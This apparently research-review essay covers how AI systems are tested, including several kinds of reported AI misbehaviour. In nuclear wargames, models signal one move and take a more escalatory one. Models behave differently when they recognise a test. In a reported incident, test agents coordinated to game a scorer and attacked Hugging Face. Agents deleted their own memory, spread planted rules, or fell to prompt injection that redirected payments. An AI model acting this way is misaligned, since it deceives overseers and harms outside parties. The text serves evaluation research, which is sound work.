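### Nuclear weapons in 95% of games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models lead two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games: six between each pair of models, and one between each model and a copy of itself.

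On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from an escalation ladder of 30 options, which ran from complete surrender through conventional war to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave the options values from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then declared what it intended to do (its signal) and chose its actual move, which could differ from the signal.

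Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled 72–75% of the time, compared with 50% for Gemini. At low levels of the ladder, 84% of Claude's signals matched its actions. Between 200 and 500, which includes the first use of nuclear weapons at 450, Claude went further than it had signalled in 70% of its actions. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, and quotes reasoning from the models that fits this interpretation. The gap between signal and action is weaker evidence of intent on its own. For example, Payne lists GPT-5.2's final turn in one game as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000, but the model had chosen 725 and a random accident in the simulation raised it.

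The result most likely to make headlines is that tactical nuclear weapons were in play in 95% of the games, or 20 of 21. In the exception, GPT-5.2 faced its own copy for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. A headline about AI choosing nuclear war would be misleading, though. Strategic nuclear war, the top of the ladder, occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two cases were accidents that raised a lower choice by GPT-5.2. (Some of Payne's footnotes describe them as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the main text repeatedly corrects this.)

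Even the 95% may overstate how often anyone used a weapon, because it counts every game in which a side reached 450 or higher, and some options above 450 are threats. Claude once justified a strategic nuclear threat, at 850, partly by saying that it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

A rate per game also sounds more alarming than a rate per decision. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 32 decisions. If each decision had an independent 9% chance of crossing the nuclear threshold, 95% of games would include at least one crossing. At 2%, nearly half would. Decisions within a real game depend on each other, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small risks add up.

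The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect who won. Payne finds it remarkable that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. But a concession would usually have meant losing territory, so this may show that the models understood the game. Human players might have done the same, but the study had none, so we can't tell.

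Payne showed that three leading models would readily cross the nuclear threshold in a competitive game that rewarded doing so. The models behaved differently from one another, and GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. It crossed the threshold in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. The deadlines came with different stories about what was at stake, so they may not fully explain this difference.

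### One model, three results

GPT-5.2 took part in two other studies from 2026, and its apparent willingness to use nuclear weapons ranged from almost none to almost total.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios. In the half that concerned escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model, including GPT-5.2, recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together with nuclear use, they made up between 8% (ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (GLM-4.7) of answers.

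*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found the opposite extreme. Nine models advised a country called Alpha on the last move of what the prompt described as an academic game theory simulation. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs, even when Alpha was already far ahead.

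These results are compatible because the studies gave the model different goals and consequences. But no single result measures GPT-5.2's general tendency to start a nuclear war, let alone a human leader's.

Asking a model the same question again can also change its answer. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its responses.

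In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) looked for ways to use this sensitivity. They repeated the game of Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and tried adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The table compares some of the largest effects from the three studies.

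| Change | Model and measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese prompt instead of English, scores level | Claude Sonnet 4.6, launches | 93% | 17% | Touchent |
| Japanese prompt instead of English, Alpha far ahead | Claude Sonnet 4.6, launches | 40% | 0% | Touchent |
| Adviser to North Korea instead of the United States | Average of eight models, nuclear threat or use | 10% | 31% | Jensen and colleagues |
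| Temperature of 0.01 instead of 1 | Mistral-7B, escalation score | 6.37 | 3.33 | Elbaum and Panter |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | Mistral-7B, escalation score | 6.37 | 2.76 | Elbaum and Panter |

The language a model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. When Alpha was far ahead, Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt for Claude Sonnet to write its analysis in English, and the launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. With an instruction to write it in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more strongly with their victims. This is plausible because the Japanese reasoning mentioned moral costs and lost lives more often, but nobody outside the companies can check the training data. Five of the nine models showed no effect of language, and four of those launched almost every time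 in any language.

Jensen and colleagues found a smaller effect when they added sentences telling the model that its country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, with no significant change for the other five models.

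Elbaum and Panter's most effective instruction reduced the average escalation score by 57%, and the lowest temperature reduced it by 48%. A more general instruction to weigh risks against objectives reduced it by 28%, and a summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten games per condition are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Lowering the temperature also makes a model favour its most probable answer, so it would not help if that answer were to attack.

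### A stand-in for a person or a system under test

Much of the disagreement about these studies comes from two uses of language models. One is to simulate a human leader and so learn what people might do. The other is to test the model itself, because a government might let it advise or act.

A language model can stand in for people in a simulated crisis only if it behaves as they do. Evidence from Lamparth and colleagues suggests that the models of 2024 did so only in part, and that they failed badly at representing different kinds of people. Later evidence that models are sensitive to details such as the language of the game makes them harder still to use as stand-ins. If Claude launches in 93% of games in English and 17% in Japanese, a researcher who wants to predict a leader's behaviour has no reason to prefer either figure without data from people.

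Payne thinks models could become a powerful tool for studying crises once researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that calibration would be easy in one sense, since changing a few words or the temperature can move the average a long way. But this creates the same problem as in artificial markets, where models with different feedback can match the same calm days. Two prompts might both reproduce the experts' choices near Taiwan but lead to different choices in a nuclear crisis, for which there are hardly any real decisions to compare them with.

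Whether the model behaves like a person matters little if the model is the system under test. Suppose a defence ministry wants a language model to draft options for ministers during a crisis. The ministry needs to know what the model will recommend, whether or not a human adviser would recommend the same. A tendency to threaten nuclear war would be a serious fault even if some human leaders shared it.

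The test then has to resemble the deployment. It should use the same version of the model, with the ministry's own prompts, documents, tools and working language, and repeat each situation often enough to reveal rare answers. A ministry in Tokyo would learn little from English prompts alone. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model set up for real use may behave differently than it did in their benchmark and needs separate testing. Even a faithful copy of the deployment may not be enough if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

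Sensitivity to prompts can be useful, because an instruction that halves escalation is a possible safeguard that the ministry could test on its own system. The ministry would also have to check that the system still gave good advice. Elbaum and Panter measured escalation but not whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that surrendered to every threat could have scored very well.

If the model only gives advice, people still make the decisions. Rivera and colleagues consider this safer than letting the model act, but they warn that busy officials may start following its recommendations with little thought. A test that records only the model's answers would not show whether this happens. Officials would have to take part, preferably under time pressure, so that the ministry could see how often they reject a bad recommendation.

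Some simulations need both kinds of resemblance. If the ministry's adviser faces a foreign government led by people, the adviser must match the deployed system and the counterpart must behave like a human leader. Payne found that opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, but those opponents were language models. The figure might be relevant to a crisis in which both governments relied on similar models, but it is weak evidence of how a human leader would respond to the same threat. Human experts could play the other side, as they do in ordinary wargames, but the ministry could then no longer run hundreds of games cheaply.

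## Do AI agents act in a test as they do in deployment?

A ministry that wants to know how its AI adviser would act in a crisis can run a copy of it in the simulation, as researchers did with AI investors. Simulations of drivers and human traders rely on models of how people behave, which are a large source of error. Running a copy of the adviser itself seems to avoid that error. If two companies each supply a copy of their agent, a tester can simulate a million encounters between the two before they meet in deployment.

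However, an exact copy of an agent has to include more than the AI model. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six AI agents for two weeks with their own email accounts, chat channels and files. The agents could edit all their files, including their operating instructions. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to write a "constitution" with him and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. A test of a copy of Ash made before the edit would have shown nothing wrong, even though the copy would have had the same model, memory and link.

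The recent conversation also affects how an agent acts. When a researcher took the display name of Ash's owner in a channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed the deception and refused to obey. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the false name and deleted its own memory files on request. A tester who copied only the model and its files could get either result, depending on where the test conversation began.

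Even a complete copy of a deployed agent can behave differently in a test. It may recognise the test, it may interact only with scripts or copies of itself, and its tools and scoring may differ from those in deployment.

### When the agent recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's recognition that it is in a test. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 1% of the cases it believes are real. Its testers can see misbehaviour only in the other 10% of tests, so they measure a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate.

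The error can be larger if a crisis requires two such agents to misbehave. If they do so independently, both misbehave in 1% × 1% of real encounters, or 1 in 10,000. The rate in testing depends on whether they recognise the same tests:

- If they recognise tests independently, each misbehaves in 0.1% of tests, and both do so in 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million. Testing understates the danger a hundredfold.
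- If they recognise the same tests, both are unaware in 10% of them, and both misbehave in 1 in 10,000 of those, or 1 in 100,000 of all tests. Testing understates the danger tenfold.

With five agents instead of two, the test would understate the danger 100,000-fold in the first case and still only tenfold in the second. Copies of one model probably recognise much the same tests because they notice the same clues, while agents from different developers may notice different clues. A test that mixes agents from different developers is more realistic in one respect, but it could understate the risk of a joint failure by more.

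Agents can also warn each other. Shapira and colleagues describe an exchange in which one agent told another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy. If each agent in the example told the other whenever it recognized a test, both would be unaware in only 1% of tests. The measured rate of joint failures would stay at one in a million, but each agent's own measured rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%.

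The 90% in the example is invented, and the real figure depends heavily on how researchers measure awareness. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured it in three ways for the company's GPT-5.2 model. First, they gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Second, they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Third, they searched that reasoning for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process.

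| Source of the transcripts | Copy classified it as a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first measure shows that the model can recognise a test when someone asks, but not that it was thinking about tests while it worked. The second probably misses some awareness, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The correction to a measured rate depends heavily on which measure testers use. If the agent in the example recognised 27% of tests, its testers would measure a rate of 0.73%, close to the true 1%. At 99.99%, they would measure 0.0001%, ten thousand times too low.

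Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, describes a shift towards models recognising tests without saying so. According to the post, Anthropic accidentally penalised some of the written reasoning of its Mythos and Opus 4.7 models during training, and the system cards (the safety reports published with the models) treat this as a significant concern. A model trained this way may learn to leave out whatever its monitors dislike. If so, fewer mentions of testing would not show that the model recognises fewer tests.

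### Does awareness change behaviour?

Recognising a test distorts the results only if the agent then behaves differently. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI say that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, citing work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. Williams and colleagues also found that when GPT-5.2 reasoned about testing or oversight, this seemed to affect its decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated everyday use. They judged this from the model's written reasons, which may not be its real ones.

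An experiment that reduces a model's awareness of being tested and changes nothing else would be better evidence. Anthropic came close to this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Longterm Wiki, an unsigned secondary source. Its researchers suppressed a pattern of activity inside the model that distinguishes tests from conversations. The model then mentioned testing in between 0% and 40% of cases, down from about 80%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

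If these figures are right, the original score of zero was partly a product of the test, but they don't give the rate in real use. The model still mentioned testing in some versions of the experiment, so the true rate could be higher. Suppressing part of a network can also disrupt abilities unrelated to recognising tests, so the true rate could also be lower. Comparing the result with the effect of suppressing unrelated patterns can help separate these explanations.

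### Who meets whom

A tester also has to choose the agent's partners, and the easiest partners to obtain are further copies of the same model. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, created a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents shop on behalf of customers and other AI agents represent businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The largest version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays. Its score for a purchase is

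U = V × F − P

where P is the price, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and V is what the customer would pay to have everything, set at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, V is $40. A suitable meal for $18 scores 22, but the same meal at a restaurant without the requested live music scores −18. Many real customers would be happy with the second meal, so an agent can look much worse in this market than it would to the person it serves.

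When each customer's agent received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But every model strongly preferred the first offer it received. Depending on the model and type of business, agents accepted the first of three offers 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total score fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

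A preference for the first offer does little harm in a single purchase. But if every customer's agent has it, businesses gain more by answering quickly than by improving what they sell, and Bansal and colleagues warn of an arms race over speed. The simulation revealed that the agents shared this weakness, but it could not show such a race because neither the agents nor the market learned from earlier purchases.

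Businesses could also write false claims or hidden instructions into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these, but some attacks redirected all of the GPT-4o agents' payments to the dishonest business. A single-model market would therefore look either safe or badly broken, depending on the model. Bansal and colleagues report results one model at a time, so the study doesn't show what happens when an agent that resists these attacks competes with another company's agent that doesn't.

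The *Agents of Chaos* study gave six agents real email and a real chat service, and 20 researchers tried to make them fail. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared one chat server. The other two ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another, so agents running on different companies' models did not meet on either server.

Some of the failures came from the agents' influence on each other. Ash shared its constitution with another agent without being asked, so rules that a stranger had planted in one agent could spread to others. In another experiment, a researcher told Ash and an agent called Flux to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). That is a small number of tokens, but neither agent ended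 the conversation, and they began to design a coordination system that nobody had requested.

Flux's owner panicked and shut down an earlier "endless" conversation, but the researchers later discovered that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. In a mixed group of people and agents, it can be hard to tell which is keeping a problem going.

Identical partners can also cause failures. Flux once mistook its earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Sorting out the confusion took about six minutes. Agents with different models and writing styles might be less likely to make this error, although they could have other misunderstandings.

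The study reports one encounter with an agent from outside the group. A researcher had asked Ash to delete an email containing a made-up password, and Ash described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, presenting its own behaviour as principled. The outside agent, which Ash did not know, then put Ash on its "arrests" list for stealing credentials.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. For that purpose, 20 inventive people and six agents can be enough. The failed attacks they describe are harder to interpret. One agent refused more than 14 variations of a request disguised as a system command, but another attempt might have worked, since several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them succeeded.

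### Tools that shape the failure

The password incident also shows how a test's tools can determine what goes wrong. Ash's set-up was incomplete, so it had no tool for deleting a single email. After the researcher insisted, Ash reset its whole email program. It lost access to its email, but the message it meant to delete stayed on the provider's server. An agent that could delete a single email might have done no damage.

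Ash still showed poor judgement, since it could have asked the researcher to change the password. But a company whose agents have better tools can't assume that its agents would fail in the same way or as often. Missing tools can also hide failures. Scheduled tasks often failed to run during the study, and people started most of what the agents did, so the agents had little chance to make mistakes on their own.

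### A test that became an attack

In July 2026, agents in a test attacked a real company. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

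Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. Hundreds of agents broke into a real company, and METR concludes that they did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached a solution and partly wanted to get round that check, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set one up.

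This is the reverse of the worked example, in which the agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test. These agents recognised that they were being tested and, to get a good score, did things they also recognised were not allowed. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of the tests it recognises and in 1% of the cases it takes to be real. If it recognises 90% of tests, its testers will measure a rate of 4.6%, nearly five times the true rate. To correct the result, they need to know both how often the agent recognises a test and whether recognition makes it behave better or worse.

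The agents also did not decide independently. Of 533 agents already active on the shared message board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. If one agent misbehaves in 1% of encounters and the other follows it nine times out of ten, they misbehave together in 0.9% of encounters. That is 90 times as often as two independent agents that each misbehave in 1% of encounters. The 533 agents are not a random sample, since most agents on the board were already looking for ways to cheat. Even so, multiplying the failure rates of isolated agents would have given a far too low estimate.

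Testing the agents one at a time might have revealed their tendency to cheat, but not their cooperation. According to METR, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and together they achieved things a single agent probably could not have.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI research model, and nearly all the others were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents often understood messages that seem too short to make sense on their own, which METR thinks may be because they were similar models with similar tasks. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to cooperate in certain situations. Agents from rival companies might cooperate less readily, but the incident provides no evidence either way.

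METR's explanation of why the agents acted as they did is less certain than its count of the agents. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI and could not read all of the more than one thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. METR warns that these copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

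The attack was real, but it did not arise in an ordinary deployment, since few customers give thousands of agents an impossible task with an automatic score. The incident is strong evidence that such agents can produce a multi-agent crisis, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do so in everyday work.

### Tests built from real conversations

If the format of a test gives it away, testers can start from real use instead. In the OpenAI study, the copy of GPT-5.2 that picked out the tests seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Williams and colleagues therefore built tests from recorded ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying information:

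1. They chose conversations with an earlier model at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. Another model checked the replies for known and new kinds of misbehaviour, which gave a forecast of how often each kind would occur after release.
4. After the release, the researchers compared the forecast with real use.

The copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The model also mentioned testing about as rarely in the simulations as in real use. These results support the idea that tests built from recorded deployment are harder to recognise, although they come from OpenAI's researchers studying the company's own models.

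When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for an older set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were about as good overall as assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation used the exact model that was going to be released and predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and relatively little to the use of older conversations.

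Agents that use many tools are harder to simulate, because a tester can't run an unreleased agent on live systems to see what it does. For coding agents, the team had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had no extra help, a model that compared a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still find clues that this one missed.

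This approach works less well for a crisis between agents. The new model writes only the next reply, so nobody in the recorded conversation can respond to it, just as a car in replayed traffic can't brake for the car being tested. In early experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts covered only one model's replies. A crisis between agents may develop over many exchanges. Testers could start from a recorded meeting between two agents and let copies of both continue it. As with rival robotaxis, both developers would have to supply their programs, at least to a neutral tester.

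An agent may also take a simulated crisis for a test, however well testers build it, because real crises are so rare. Suppose an agent will meet one real crisis in its working life, and its developer puts it through 1,000 simulated ones. An agent that knows this should take any crisis for a test, since it would be right 1,000 times out of 1,001. The measurement can still be valid, because if the agent can't tell the real crisis from the simulated ones, it will take the real one for a test too and act the same way. Whether an agent can tell tests from real use therefore matters more than whether it suspects a test.

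Recorded conversations also contain few dangerous moments. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest a form of importance sampling but warn that old conversations may not bring out dangers created by a new model's abilities. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations do not include hundreds of agents working together, so reweighting them could not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face.

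## How far can a few real events check a simulation?

One or two real crises are far too few to build a simulator from, but researchers can use one as a test. In *hindcasting*, they fit the simulator to data that exclude the crisis, start it from the conditions just before the crisis, and see whether it produces something similar.

A real event can check a simulation only if it was kept out of the data used to build and tune that simulation. The University of Virginia's model of the 2010 Flash Crash doesn't meet this standard, because its builders based the traders' behaviour partly on data from the day of the crash. Similarly, if engineers tune a traffic model to police crash statistics, its match with those statistics doesn't count as a successful hindcast. Even when the event is kept out of the data, modellers know how it ended, and this may influence which rules they include.

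A fair hindcast also needs to test the simulation on ordinary days. A market model that simulates a crash every afternoon would reproduce the crash of 6 May 2010, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish that day from an ordinary one.

### Why one success is weak evidence

Many mechanisms can make a simulated market fall, so a simulator with the wrong one can easily reproduce a real crash. Suppose a simulator has a 50% chance of having the right mechanism. With the right one, it would reproduce a given crisis 90% of the time, and with a wrong one, 50% of the time. Reproducing one crisis then raises the probability that the mechanism is right to only 64%. Reproducing three unrelated crises would raise it to 85%, provided that nobody adjusted the simulator in between, but few fields have that many to test against.

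A more detailed hindcast gives stronger evidence. If the simulator also had to reproduce the order in which different traders withdrew, and a wrong mechanism would do so only 5% of the time, one success would raise the probability that the mechanism is right to 95%.

Published successes deserve some extra doubt. If ten teams each simulate a wrong mechanism that has a one in four chance of reproducing the crisis, there is a 94% chance that at least one team will succeed, and successful teams are the most likely to publish.

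Two simulators that reproduce the last crisis equally well can also make different predictions about the next one. In the simple formula for forced selling, a larger shock with weaker feedback (k = 0.8) can produce the same 10% fall as a smaller shock with stronger feedback (k = 0.9), so both versions pass the hindcast. For a 3% shock, however, the first version predicts a 15% fall and the second a 30% fall. And the next crisis may follow a different path because people respond to the last one, as British pension funds did when they built up reserves after 2022.

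### From near misses to crashes

A *near miss* is a dangerous encounter that ends without harm. Near misses could help link ordinary data to crises because they are much more common than crises. In simulated tests of automated cars, they occur a thousand times more often than crashes, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*.

The simplest way to use near misses is to assume a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes. At a thousand near misses per crash, an intersection with 3,000 near misses a year should have three crashes a year. But the ratio may differ between slow and fast roads, and an automated car that keeps a generous distance but brakes badly in an emergency could have fewer near misses and more crashes than a human driver. *Extreme value theory* doesn't need a fixed ratio, which *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) counts as an advantage. This branch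 of statistics, which hydrologists and financial analysts also use, estimates the probability of events more extreme than any on record.

Engineers first record the smallest time to collision in each encounter. They choose a threshold h, perhaps 1.5 seconds, and treat every encounter below it as a near miss. If the threshold is strict enough, the amounts by which these encounters fall below it approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This has only two parameters: a scale σ, which reflects how far below the threshold a typical near miss falls, and a shape ξ (xi), which determines how quickly the more extreme cases become rare. In a crash the time to collision reaches zero, so

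P(crash | near miss) = (1 + ξh/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Multiplying this by the number of near misses in a year gives the expected number of crashes. No crash records are necessary.

The answer depends heavily on ξ. With h = 1.5 seconds and σ = 0.3 seconds, the formula gives:

| Shape ξ | Probability that a near miss is a crash | Crashes per 2,000 near misses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
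| 0 (the limiting case, e^(−h/σ)) | 1 in 150 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 58 | 35 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could hardly distinguish 2 crashes from 35. The result also depends on the threshold, because a loose one includes ordinary driving and a strict one leaves few encounters to fit. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (2025) warns that an arbitrary choice can bias the result, and estimates the threshold from the data together with the other parameters.

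### Predictions against police records

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, applied the method to simulated traffic at five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They simulated an hour of traffic at each intersection five times, with volumes matched to the weekday morning peak. One set of runs used a standard rule-based driver model, and another used a neural network trained on over 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They fitted the distribution to the simulated near misses and compared the predicted crashes with police records for 2021 to 2023. The fit did not use the police records, so the comparison was a kind of hindcast.

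Near misses from the neural network gave predictions consistent with the records. Those from the rule-based model gave no meaningful predictions, although that model ran with its default settings and might have done better after tuning. Simply counting the crashes that the neural network produced predicted the real rate poorly. The network seems to reproduce driving well up to a near miss but not through to a crash, as one would expect from training data with many near misses and almost no crashes.

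"In line with the records" is a fairly loose standard because crashes at a single intersection are rare. If an intersection has three crashes in three years, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 a year. A prediction could be several times too high or too low and still fall within that range. In addition, the simulations represent only the morning peak, while crashes happen at all hours.

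Earlier studies that estimated crashes from near misses in real traffic had mixed results. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, observed 12 intersections for eight hours each, and their estimates fell within the confidence intervals of the recorded crashes at seven. Perfect estimates would have done so at 11 or 12. They calculated that three to six weeks of observation would be about as informative as four years of crash records. Hussain, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, filmed three Australian intersections for four weekdays each and report that their estimates of rear-end crashes fell within the intervals for observed crashes. They also mention an earlier study of freeway lane changes that had relatively large errors.

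These results support the method for human drivers at ordinary intersections, but not yet for collisions between two automated fleets, for which there are hardly any crash records to compare with.

Near misses can also help with training, which doesn't require an accurate crash rate. In July 2026, University of Michigan Engineering reported that training a vehicle's software on a mixture of crashes and near misses had improved its safety performance by 90% in tests at the Mcity test track. The researchers hope this will reduce the "seesaw problem", in which training away one failure creates another. The announcement doesn't define the safety measure, so the 90% is hard to compare with other results, and it doesn't show how often the vehicle would crash on the road.

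### Forecasting rare answers from language models

Extreme value theory requires a measure of how close each case came to the harm. Language models have no obvious equivalent of the gap between two cars, because an answer either contains dangerous instructions or doesn't. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a query would produce a harmful answer. A query that gets a refusal today might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, which makes it more dangerous than one that would do so once in a billion.

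As the number of queries grows, the highest probability of a harmful answer to any one of them, p, tends to rise predictably. The method assumes that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose p is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries and seen only refusals would then have good reason to expect harmful answers after release.

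Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten most dangerous queries in each test set. The queries were attempts to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one bell-shaped curve to all the queries. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

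They also forecast how often instructions to the model, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A model's choice between two listed actions may differ from what it would do as an agent with real tools.

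*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts for a set of 7,725 queries, using 30% of them to forecast the risk in the other 70%. The second group is a little over twice as large as the first, so this is a much shorter extrapolation than Jones and colleagues attempt.

Both works assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on more queries of the same kind, not on real use, and say that real attackers may adapt to the model. OpenAI's worst forecast for its released models was wrong mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one, so better extrapolation would not have corrected it.

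Researchers could try the same method on agents that interact. They would start copies of two agents from thousands of recorded encounters, run each encounter many times with different random choices, and score its danger by how often it ends in a crisis. This would distinguish degrees of danger even among encounters that nearly always end well. It would take far more computation than testing single answers, and an encounter could get a high score only if the simulated agents were capable of the same joint failure as the real ones.

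### When the crisis is not a worse near miss

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* describes the key assumption that the process behaves smoothly enough to be extrapolated to levels nobody has observed. This means the crisis has to be a more extreme case of the near miss. If cars pass with gaps of a metre, half a metre and 20 centimetres, the same process that produced the narrow gaps could also produce a collision. But a collision caused by a sudden software fault might follow a thousand passes with wide gaps that gave no warning.

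The three-aircraft fault in ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, arises through a different mechanism from near misses between two aircraft. Nobody could have predicted it from those near misses, however many were recorded, because it cannot occur without a third aircraft.

Overloaded support staff, as in the San Francisco power cut, create a different kind of break. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute, a standard queueing formula gives an average delay of 8 seconds when 2 requests arrive each minute and only a minute when 9 arrive, but above 10 the delay grows without limit. A forecaster who fitted a gentle curve to delays on quiet days would miss the gridlock, although one who knew the staff's capacity would expect it.

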